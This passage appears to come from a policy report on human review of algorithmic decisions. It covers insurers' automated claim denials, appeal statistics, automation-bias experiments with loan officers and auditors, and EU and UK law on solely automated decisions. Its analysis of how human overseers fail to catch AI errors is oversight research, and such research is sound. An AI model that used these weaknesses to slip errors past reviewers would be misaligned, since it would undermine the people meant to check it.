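In practice, few people appeal. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. In 2023, according to Potter, about 12% of refused prior authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage went to appeal. If 90% of appeals against wrongful refusals succeeded, about 56% of wrongly refused patients would have to appeal to correct even half the errors.

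Appeals are much better at revealing a faulty rule than at correcting individual cases. The physician Nick van Terheyden appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, which had confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Applied consistently, that reasoning would rule out paying for anyone's first positive test. If one bad rule causes 1,000 wrong refusals, and 1% of patients appeal with a 90% chance of success, about nine refusals will be reversed and the insurer is almost certain to lose at least one appeal. Even if only 0.2% appealed, the chance of losing at least one would be about 83%. Paying only the patients who win leaves the rule in place, but an insurer that traced each lost appeal to its cause and reopened similar refusals could correct far more than nine.

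### Why the success rate of appeals is not an error rate

Press coverage and social media posts often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. Potter explains that this figure comes from the lawsuit and refers to the refusals that patients challenged. It is weak evidence about the refusals they didn't challenge, as these two imaginary insurers show.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
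| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals, all successful | 90 | 90 |
| Appeals against correct refusals, all unsuccessful | 10 | 10 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |

Each insurer receives 100 appeals and loses 90, although B makes nine times as many errors as A. At A, patients with a good case are much more likely to appeal than patients with a bad one, perhaps because their doctors encourage them. At B, good and bad cases are equally likely to be appealed.

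In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed about 10% of all refusals. The error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the unappealed refusals were correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. For nH Predict, Potter reports an alleged appeal rate of 0.2%. With a 90% success rate, the error rate could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%.

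Even the lower figure is based on the assumption that every successful appeal exposes an error. Some appeals succeed because the patient's doctor sends records that the insurer didn't have, so the original refusal may have been reasonable. An insurer may also concede a cheap claim to avoid a hearing. Appeals can also fail to correct errors. If van Terheyden had given up after his first appeal, the insurer's refusal would have been counted as correct in the statistics.

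An insurer can estimate its error rate by having independent doctors review the full files for a random sample of all its refusals. If the doctors disagree with 40 out of 400 refusals, the error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Reviewing 400 files at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent about that long signing 300,000 refusals.

### When a correction comes too late

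Van Terheyden lost his first appeal but went on to an outside reviewer, who decided seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary. Cigna eventually paid. Because he had already had the test, the late payment made up for most of the harm. Cigna similarly says that PxDx reviews take place after treatment and don't deny anyone care.

This defence doesn't apply to decisions made before or during treatment. When a plan stops covering a nursing facility, the patient has to leave or pay for the care themselves, which few people can afford for long. Medicare Advantage has a four-level appeals process, and a patient who wins at the third level may by then have gone home and fallen. Repaying the bill doesn't undo the injury, so the refusal is irreversible for that patient, and c is close to zero however fair the appeal.

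The court in Minnesota accepted this reasoning when it let the nH Predict case continue. Patients must normally complete all four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. The judge waived the requirement, partly because some patients had reportedly suffered worsening injuries or died after losing coverage. The judge also relied on the allegation that UnitedHealth issued new refusals after successful appeals and paid the few claims that got near the end, so that almost nobody could finish the process.

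The same ruling mentions an earlier case in which a patient suffered no irreparable harm because benefits continued during the appeal. This suggests a way to allow more time to correct errors. If an insurer keeps paying until an independent reviewer has decided, a wrong refusal costs the patient nothing in the meantime. The insurer will pay for some days that the plan didn't cover, and more patients will probably appeal, but the insurer can reduce this cost by reviewing faster.

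### Letting software approve but not refuse

An insurer can also design its system so that an algorithm or AI agent may approve claims but only people may refuse them. UnitedHealth says its care coordinators work under this kind of limit. Cigna describes PxDx as a system for automatic approvals, and a matching list can serve that purpose well, but the safeguard depends on a doctor opening the file when a claim doesn't match.

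Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 small claims, and its software pays 9,000 and sends 1,000 to staff. If 2% of the automatic payments are wrong and each costs $200, the insurer loses $36,000. Reviewing all 9,000 for 15 minutes each would take staff 2,250 hours, which would almost certainly cost more. They can instead spend 250 hours on the other 1,000. The software can't wrongly refuse anyone, so most of its mistakes lose the insurer money rather than deprive a patient of treatment, which gives the insurer a good reason to look for them itself.

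Allianz is more cautious with its AI agents in Australia. Its Project Nemo, launched in 2025, uses seven agents to review claims of less than A$500 for food that spoiled during a power cut. The agents check the policy and the weather and look for signs of fraud, but a person makes the final decision on payment.

The insurer doesn't always bear the cost of a wrong approval. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, so the employer pays for the insurer's mistakes. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that six employers have sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it improperly approved claims in such plans and charged undisclosed fees. An ordinary insurer can also pass its losses on through higher premiums. Some wrong approvals also harm patients directly, and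 Muney said Cigna's list was also meant to exclude care that could hurt them.

Doctors and laboratories may also learn which diagnosis codes get paid automatically, so the insurer needs to keep auditing a random share of approvals. If the software approves most claims in seconds and the others wait for weeks, the delay can harm patients and may work like a refusal. Reviewers may also treat the lack of an automatic approval as a recommendation to refuse, and experiments on human reviewers suggest this risk is real.

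### What the new insurance rules require of reviewers

Since 1 January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

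A doctor who signed a batch of refusals as ProPublica described would not meet this standard, because a doctor cannot consider a patient's history without looking at it. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. It requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically, but not to publish how often their doctors overrule the tools. A doctor who opens every file but always accepts the software's suggestion could be hard to distinguish from one who makes an independent judgement.

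Other states have followed with somewhat different rules. Since September 2025, Texas has barred the firms that review care for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, though they may use one for administrative support and fraud detection. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each refusal based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Arizona's rule most directly targets reviews done in name only, but it is hard to enforce because an examiner who sees only a signature can't tell what the doctor relied on. Records of which files the doctor opened, and for how long, would help.

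These laws don't cover every patient. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, which is why the nH Predict plaintiffs lost most of their claims. It also largely exempts plans that employers fund themselves from state rules. Medicare's own rules require a doctor or another suitable professional to review a refusal based on medical necessity. Under Medicare guidance from February 2024, a plan may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone.

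The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate, issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had adopted it by the end of 2025. The bulletin expects each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems, with controls that reflect the possible harm to consumers and how far people are involved in the final decision, but it doesn't specify what a reviewer must do with an individual claim. The NAIC has also developed a tool that helps examiners ask which AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them and what data they rely on, and twelve states agreed to pilot it in 2026. The tool could be useful for claims if examiners also ask for the results of random re-reviews, because a written programme can look sound even when reviewers don't open the claim files.

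The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. These include most claims tools, because the Act's high-risk list for insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The authority expects insurers to assign responsibility for human oversight, train the people who carry it out, and adjust its extent to the risk. It also expects customers to have a way to seek redress in addition to oversight throughout the system's life, so an insurer couldn't satisfy the opinion with an appeals process alone. The authority plans to examine, two years after publication, how supervisors apply the opinion, so evidence of its effect on claims reviewers is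 unlikely before late 2027.

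## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Rules that require a doctor or an analyst to approve an AI system's decision protect people only if the reviewer notices when the decision is wrong. Researchers have tested reviewers in lending, auditing, medicine and other fields, with widely varying results. In one experiment on credit decisions, people caught from 31% to 95% of errors, depending on the type of error and on what they could see of the system's reasoning.

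### Automation bias and complacency

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems of its human operators rather than eliminate them. Engineers typically automated the routine work and left operators responsible for abnormal conditions, so the operators got little practice but had to take over when the situation was most difficult. A bank does much the same when it has an AI agent close ordinary alerts and leave unusual ones to an analyst.

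Psychologists later studied the problem in aviation, medicine and the military. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished complacency from automation bias and explained both by how people divide their limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), summarising their work, describes complacency as the tendency to rely on automated advice and automation bias as the tendency to adopt it without independent verification.

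*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. An analyst makes an error of commission by agreeing to close the café's alert because the agent wrongly recommends it, and an error of omission by overlooking the owner's second account because the agent didn't mention it. People can also trust a system too little, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Reluctance to follow a machine's advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, mattered in the largest of these experiments with bankers.

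### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in lending and hiring. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The researchers measured how well the applicants would do a job by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They measured how reliably the applicants would repay a loan by lending them a small sum, which tripled, and letting them decide how much to return.

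The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. 460 worked without AI, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional based on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

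Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often disregarded the AI's grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Having an AI did not increase the professionals' earnings compared with working without one.

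These reviewers often overrode the AI system, but their overrides did not remove the discrimination because they didn't target the recommendations that gender or nationality had distorted. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors, even though a bank that tracked it would have considered these reviewers very independent.

The reviewers also had their own biases. When the researchers asked them before the task which applicants they preferred, Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. A bank that tests only its software for discrimination would miss this, since a biased person with the final say can make unfair decisions even when the model is fair.

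In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the final decisions, including the overrides, for bias.

The experiment is a better guide to fairness than to error-catching in general. Following the generic AI was profitable, so the professionals had to give up money to avoid discriminating. They also knew about the flaw in advance, whereas someone reviewing a capital return usually has to find it. But they knew only six facts about each applicant and had only a few euros at stake, while a real loan officer can ask questions and may lose their job over a bad decision.

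### When a reviewer makes the result better

Overrides can do more harm than good if reviewers can't tell the AI's errors from its correct decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone, using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

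On average, human-AI pairs did slightly worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pairs did clearly better than the human alone (g = 0.64), so AI usually helped people, but adding a person often didn't improve on the AI's own performance.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where the human was more accurate than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a human made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of experiments that the meta-analysis covers used the same design for different tasks:

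| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as when an analyst closes or escalates an alert. They did better when they created something, such as a text, though that gain (g = 0.19) could be due to chance. The results varied widely between experiments, and nearly all of the experiments predate today's language models. Newer models outperform people at more tasks, which by this analysis should make it harder for human reviewers to improve on the AI's work.

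A short calculation shows why. Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share d of its errors but wrongly overturns a share f of its correct decisions. The review reduces the total number of errors only if

(1 − a) × d > a × f

If an AI system is right 98% of the time, human review reduces errors only when the share of errors the reviewer catches is more than 49 times the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns. Suppose a bank's system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors removes 120, but wrongly overturning 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions adds 196, so the bank ends up with 276 errors instead of 200.

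This counts all errors as equally bad. With money-laundering alerts, a bank may reasonably accept many needless overrides to avoid missing one launderer. It has less reason to accept them in credit decisions, where overturning a correct approval harms the applicant.

### Which errors people notice

In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), the UK's FCA measured how well people notice different kinds of error. It asked 8,860 British adults to imagine that they had applied for credit. Each judged five decisions made by a simple algorithm, three of them wrong, and earned money for every correct answer. One wrong decision relied on a debt collection record that the applicant didn't have. Another was based only on the number of debt collection accounts and rejected someone who earned £180,000. The third ignored relevant information, including an income of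 £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave participants different explanations of the algorithm. The table shows how many people caught each error with three of these explanations.

| What people saw | Wrong data | Reliance on one factor | Relevant factor ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| A mix of the data and the most important factors | 95% | 71% | 36% |
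| The same mix, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

People were good at spotting a mismatch between two records and much worse at noticing that the algorithm had left something out. Showing them the algorithm's rule made them even worse at noticing omissions. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule was sound. Those who saw the rule were slightly more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, although they were worse at it.

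A reviewer who checks the modified mortgages against the agent's mapping rule instead of the regulation could make the same mistake. The FCA's participants were members of the public, and an experienced analyst should know which factors matter, but even trained reviewers may easily adopt the logic they are checking.

In an experiment described in AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, auditors used a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the analysis themselves, 54% said that more work was needed and raised it with their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the analysis from somebody else. Anyone who reviews an AI agent's work is in the same position as the auditors who inherited the analysis, because the agent has chosen what to look at.

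In *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment closest to checking a regulatory return, 2,784 people compared figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports with the original tables, and could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Many compliance systems also make disagreement take extra effort. If an analyst can close an alert with one click but has to write a page to escalate it, that discourages escalation, which is the more careful choice.

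In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators at a financial technology company scored AI drafts of suspicious activity reports at 70% for completeness and estimated that the drafts saved 61% of drafting time. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the study doesn't show whether an investigator would notice a wrong date or an invented transaction.

### Explanations, scores and tired reviewers

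Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on average. Opposite effects may have offset each other, since explanations made reviewers worse in the FCA's experiment but have helped in others. A plausible reason, from research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, is that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch.

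*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports an experiment in which workers in an electronics factory used AI to look for defective products. Their median error rate was five times lower when the AI explained its assessments than when it didn't. An inspector who knows why the AI suspects a fault can check the product to see whether it is right. Explanations also helped radiologists look for lung lesions in the paper's second experiment.

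There is some evidence of this in finance. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) tested 14 analysts from two provincial securities regulators, who looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Those who received AI reports setting out the evidence for each claim found a share of the real cases that was 28 percentage points higher, and worked 43% faster, without raising significantly more false alarms. The sample was tiny, and the analysts were looking for companies' misstatements rather than the AI's. But a bank could easily copy the format. An agent that recommends closing the café's alert could link each reason to the transaction or document behind it.

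ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which explanations also helped loan officers. When officers could see the factors behind a recommendation, they overrode it about as often as before, but chose better cases to override. They were more likely to disagree when the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent with each other. As a result, they rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones. Officers who disagreed too often made worse decisions. A separate study, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company did best when they had both explanations and plenty of information about the borrower.

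Another option is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It takes longer because the analyst has to read the café's file without help. A bank may therefore want to use it only for a random share of cases or the most serious ones.

Confidence scores seem to help less than one might expect. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each decided on 50 real past applications for which the researchers knew whether the borrower had repaid on time.

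| Method | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Approve everyone | 66% |
| Specialist alone | 68% |
| Specialist with the AI's estimated chance of repayment | 70% |
| Specialist told only whether that chance was above 50% | 74% |
| AI alone | 82% |

The difference between the specialists working alone and those with the full score could be due to chance. The simple yes or no helped more because the specialists gave too much weight to their own impression. They often followed a plain "yes" but not a score of 55%. The benefit depended on the cutoff, and with cutoffs of 30% or 70% they did about as well as they had alone.

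Even in the best case, the specialists' own judgement made the results eight percentage points worse than the AI's. In this experiment the AI had all the information they had, so they had nothing to add. A compliance reviewer who sees only the agent's file is in a similar position, but one who can telephone the branch can get information that isn't in the file.

That difference probably explains why human loan officers did better at a small-business lender in China. There, AI recommends the terms of each loan, and an officer talks to the borrower for about half an hour before deciding. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. On average the officers added to profits, and they added more when their notes recorded information the AI didn't have, such as whether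 the borrower's family would help or why a lawsuit had arisen. The comparison leaves out rejected applicants, so it doesn't show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

The officers added less value during the busiest hours and around national holidays, when they were probably more tired. In July 2024 the lender began to assess them explicitly on the quality as well as the number of their loans. They then made better use of what they learned from borrowers, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm than before. Holding reviewers responsible for results is therefore not enough if they are overworked.

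Time pressure can also make mistakes worse without making them more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied 560 assessments in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample with AI support. The AI led an expert to correct a wrong judgement about whether the share was above 25% in 29 assessments, and to abandon a correct one in 38 (about 7%). Under time pressure, experts still abandoned correct judgements in about 7% of assessments, but their estimates were further from the truth.

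### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If one case in 500 contains an error and a reviewer spends five minutes on each case, the reviewer will come across an error about once in 42 hours of work. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.8% of the time. Spending one minute on each case instead of five saves about 33 hours for every error that might slip through. A manager who measures speed will notice the time saved immediately but may never learn about a missed error.

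Dell'Acqua models this formally in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. As an AI system improves, the person working with it has less reason to make an effort, so a very good system can produce a worse combined result than a mediocre one. That would explain why detection dropped with the more accurate agent in the earlier example.

Reviewers also get little practice. At one error in 500, a full-time reviewer will see only about 40 errors a year, including perhaps two or three of the most serious kind. Most of the reviewer's suspicions will also be wrong. In the FCA's experiment, people wrongly challenged roughly one in 20 correct decisions. At that rate, even a reviewer who caught every error would raise about 25 false alarms for each one. Most people would learn to raise fewer alarms, and would then probably miss more errors.

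Errors are common in most of the experiments, so they mostly avoid this problem. In the FCA's study, three of the five decisions were wrong, and the organisers had warned participants that the algorithm could make errors. The loan specialists' AI was wrong in 18% of cases. Testing reviewers on 50 errors at a rate of one in 500 would take 25,000 cases, or more than 2,000 hours. Published catch rates are therefore likely to be higher than a bank would see if its agent rarely made errors.

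A bank can make errors more common in the cases its reviewers see by planting known errors or by sending reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 10,000 decisions contain 20 errors, and a filter based on disagreement between two models selects 500 decisions that contain 12 of them. About one in 42 of the cases reviewers see will contain an error. But the other eight errors will pass without review, so the bank still needs to sample the decisions the filter didn't select.

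### From the laboratory to trained staff

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Seven studies in the survey tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Four of these found no automation bias, and the other three found much weaker evidence of it.

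In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of participants from the American public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the West Point military academy. Cadets differ from the public in more than training, so the cause of the gap is unclear. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in college admissions. Equally good models can give the same applicant different predictions, and the experts' decisions hardly changed with these arbitrary differences.

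Experts who are hard to sway may also ignore good advice. Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced auditors discounted high-quality advice from specialists because AI had supported it. The auditors probably thought they were being sceptical, but they ended up accepting more aggressive estimates from the company's management. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that professional radiologists didn't improve on average when they were given AI predictions, but did when they had more information about the patient's case.

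Trained bank analysts are probably less prone than online volunteers to accept wrong advice from an AI (automation bias), and more prone to overrule it when it is right. Laboratory studies may underestimate how well trained staff catch errors because participants have little at stake, and overestimate it because errors are frequent and the work lasts an hour instead of a year. Nobody knows which effect is larger in compliance work. The pattern of errors seems most likely to carry over from the laboratory to the workplace. People find mismatches more easily than omissions, and contribute most when they know something that the system doesn't.

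### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's School of Information, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse.

1. Many policies let governments use error-prone or controversial algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
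2. This condition protects the public only if the overseer can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. People generally can't do this reliably, and training doesn't solve the problem.
4. The rule therefore leaves the algorithm's flaws in place but makes its use look safe, which encourages agencies to adopt it.
5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the overseer, who had little chance of preventing it.

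Green concludes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

Some evidence from banking supports the claim that oversight makes a system look safer. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank that sent customers investment advice, either from AI alone or from AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, but it made customers more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was risky. These customers benefited from their trust because the advice was good, but they would have lost money if the AI had been faulty and the banker had missed it.

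The claim about blame fits finance less well. A British bank's senior managers remain answerable for what its agents do, so the bank can't legally pass responsibility to the analyst who clicked "approve". It can still discipline that analyst. And if the reporting on Cigna's 1.2-second sign-offs is right, a company can cite a signature as evidence of review even when nobody has read the file.

Most of the disagreement concerns whether people can oversee algorithms. The Chinese loan officers, the factory workers and Lu's loan evaluators all did better than the AI or the person would have done in a different arrangement. They had useful information, explanations they could check, or time to talk to the borrower. This suggests review can work if a firm staffs it with people who know the subject, gives them enough time and measures what they catch. Green's general claim is then too strong, although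 it holds for much of the review that organisations carry out.

Walter (2023) takes a position between the two in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, arguing that people should monitor AI only where evidence shows that their monitoring prevents harm in that particular case. Green would probably accept this, since he also wants evidence before adoption. Both reject the common assumption that a human reviewer is a safeguard unless proven otherwise.

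Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). Employers could fix this by hiring more overseers, but firms often buy AI systems to save staff time. If an agent handles 10,000 alerts a month, a five-minute review of each takes 833 hours, or the work of about five people. A bank that isn't willing to pay for that can review a well-chosen sample, but it must accept that no person has checked most of the agent's decisions.

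## When European and British law counts human review as real

In the EU and Britain, data protection law sets special conditions for important decisions that a machine makes alone. Those conditions still apply if a person signs off on a decision but has no real influence over it. A bank that can't properly review every AI decision therefore can't avoid the conditions just by having someone sign off on them all.

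### Article 22 and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

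A person can therefore review the decision at two points, with different legal effects. If a loan officer really decides on the application before the bank answers it, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the software refuses the loan and the officer looks at it only after the applicant objects, the decision was still solely automated, and the officer's review is one of the required safeguards. Only the earlier review can prevent a wrong refusal, because the later one corrects refusals already made and helps only people who object, which few insurance customers do.

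The GDPR doesn't define "solely", but regulators have issued guidance on its meaning. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises that guidance, which says reviewers must check the system's recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it.

### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020.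 She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score could itself be an automated decision.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the court held that it could. It worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
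2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The question before the court assumed that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

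The court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ. The lender would have to, but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The court therefore rejected SCHUFA's argument that the lender makes the decision. Its reasoning depended on how closely lenders followed the score, not on who issued the refusal. That reasoning could plausibly extend to a supplier's AI agent that recommends which customers a bank should drop, if the bank nearly always agrees.

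The result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another checks their income and savings and refuses 60. The same score is probably a decision when the first lender uses it, but perhaps not when the second does. The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly", and a credit agency may not know how each lender uses its scores.

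A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if nobody objects to it. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

A second CJEU judgment, C-203/22 of February 2025, dealt with how firms must explain automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the system used and how. Giving the customer a complicated formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

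PwC Legal concludes from the two rulings that financial firms in the EU relying on such scores need safeguards such as genuine human intervention, and must tell consumers how scores influence credit decisions. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) argues that explainable AI is essential for meeting these transparency duties. Explanations should help customers contest a refusal, but they do not replace a good reviewer. In the FCA's credit experiment, people who saw the algorithm's exact rule became worse at noticing what it had left out.

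### The five abilities in Article 14

While Article 22 concerns individual decisions, the EU's AI Act regulates the systems behind them. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this job must be able to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate. For a loan officer with a credit-scoring system, these might mean the following:

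- Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults. The officer might know that few of the borrowers in its training data were self-employed, and notice if their scores suddenly drop.
- Stay aware of automation bias. The officer might look for reasons to doubt a score before accepting it.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could mean a 62% chance of repayment or a rank among applicants.
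- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The officer could approve someone with a low score after seeing a new employment contract.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a lender, this might mean that unfinished applications stay pending instead of turning into refusals.

Article 26 adds that the firm using the system must give this role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

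Article 14 helps with problems that a bank can't easily solve alone, since a loan officer can't interrupt a system if its maker provided no way to stop it. But it doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, even though researchers had warned them about automation bias.

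### Which financial uses are high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists two financial uses as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness or credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, explain how the Commission would apply the list.

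| Use of the AI system | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
| --- | --- |
| Scoring a consumer who wants a mortgage | Yes |
| Scoring a company that wants a loan | No, even if the bank also assesses the owner |
| Approving premium credit cards or holiday loans only | No, because these are not essential services |
| Setting an interest rate from an existing score | No, unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness |
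| Detecting forged payslips in loan applications | No, because of the exception for financial fraud |
| Looking for money laundering | No, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Calculating a bank's capital requirements | No, unless the system also scores individuals |
| Pricing life or health insurance | Yes, even if the system also looks for fraud |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
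| Deciding health insurance claims | No |

A firm can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because the Commission regards human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, real human involvement takes the decision outside the rule. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, as credit scoring normally does.

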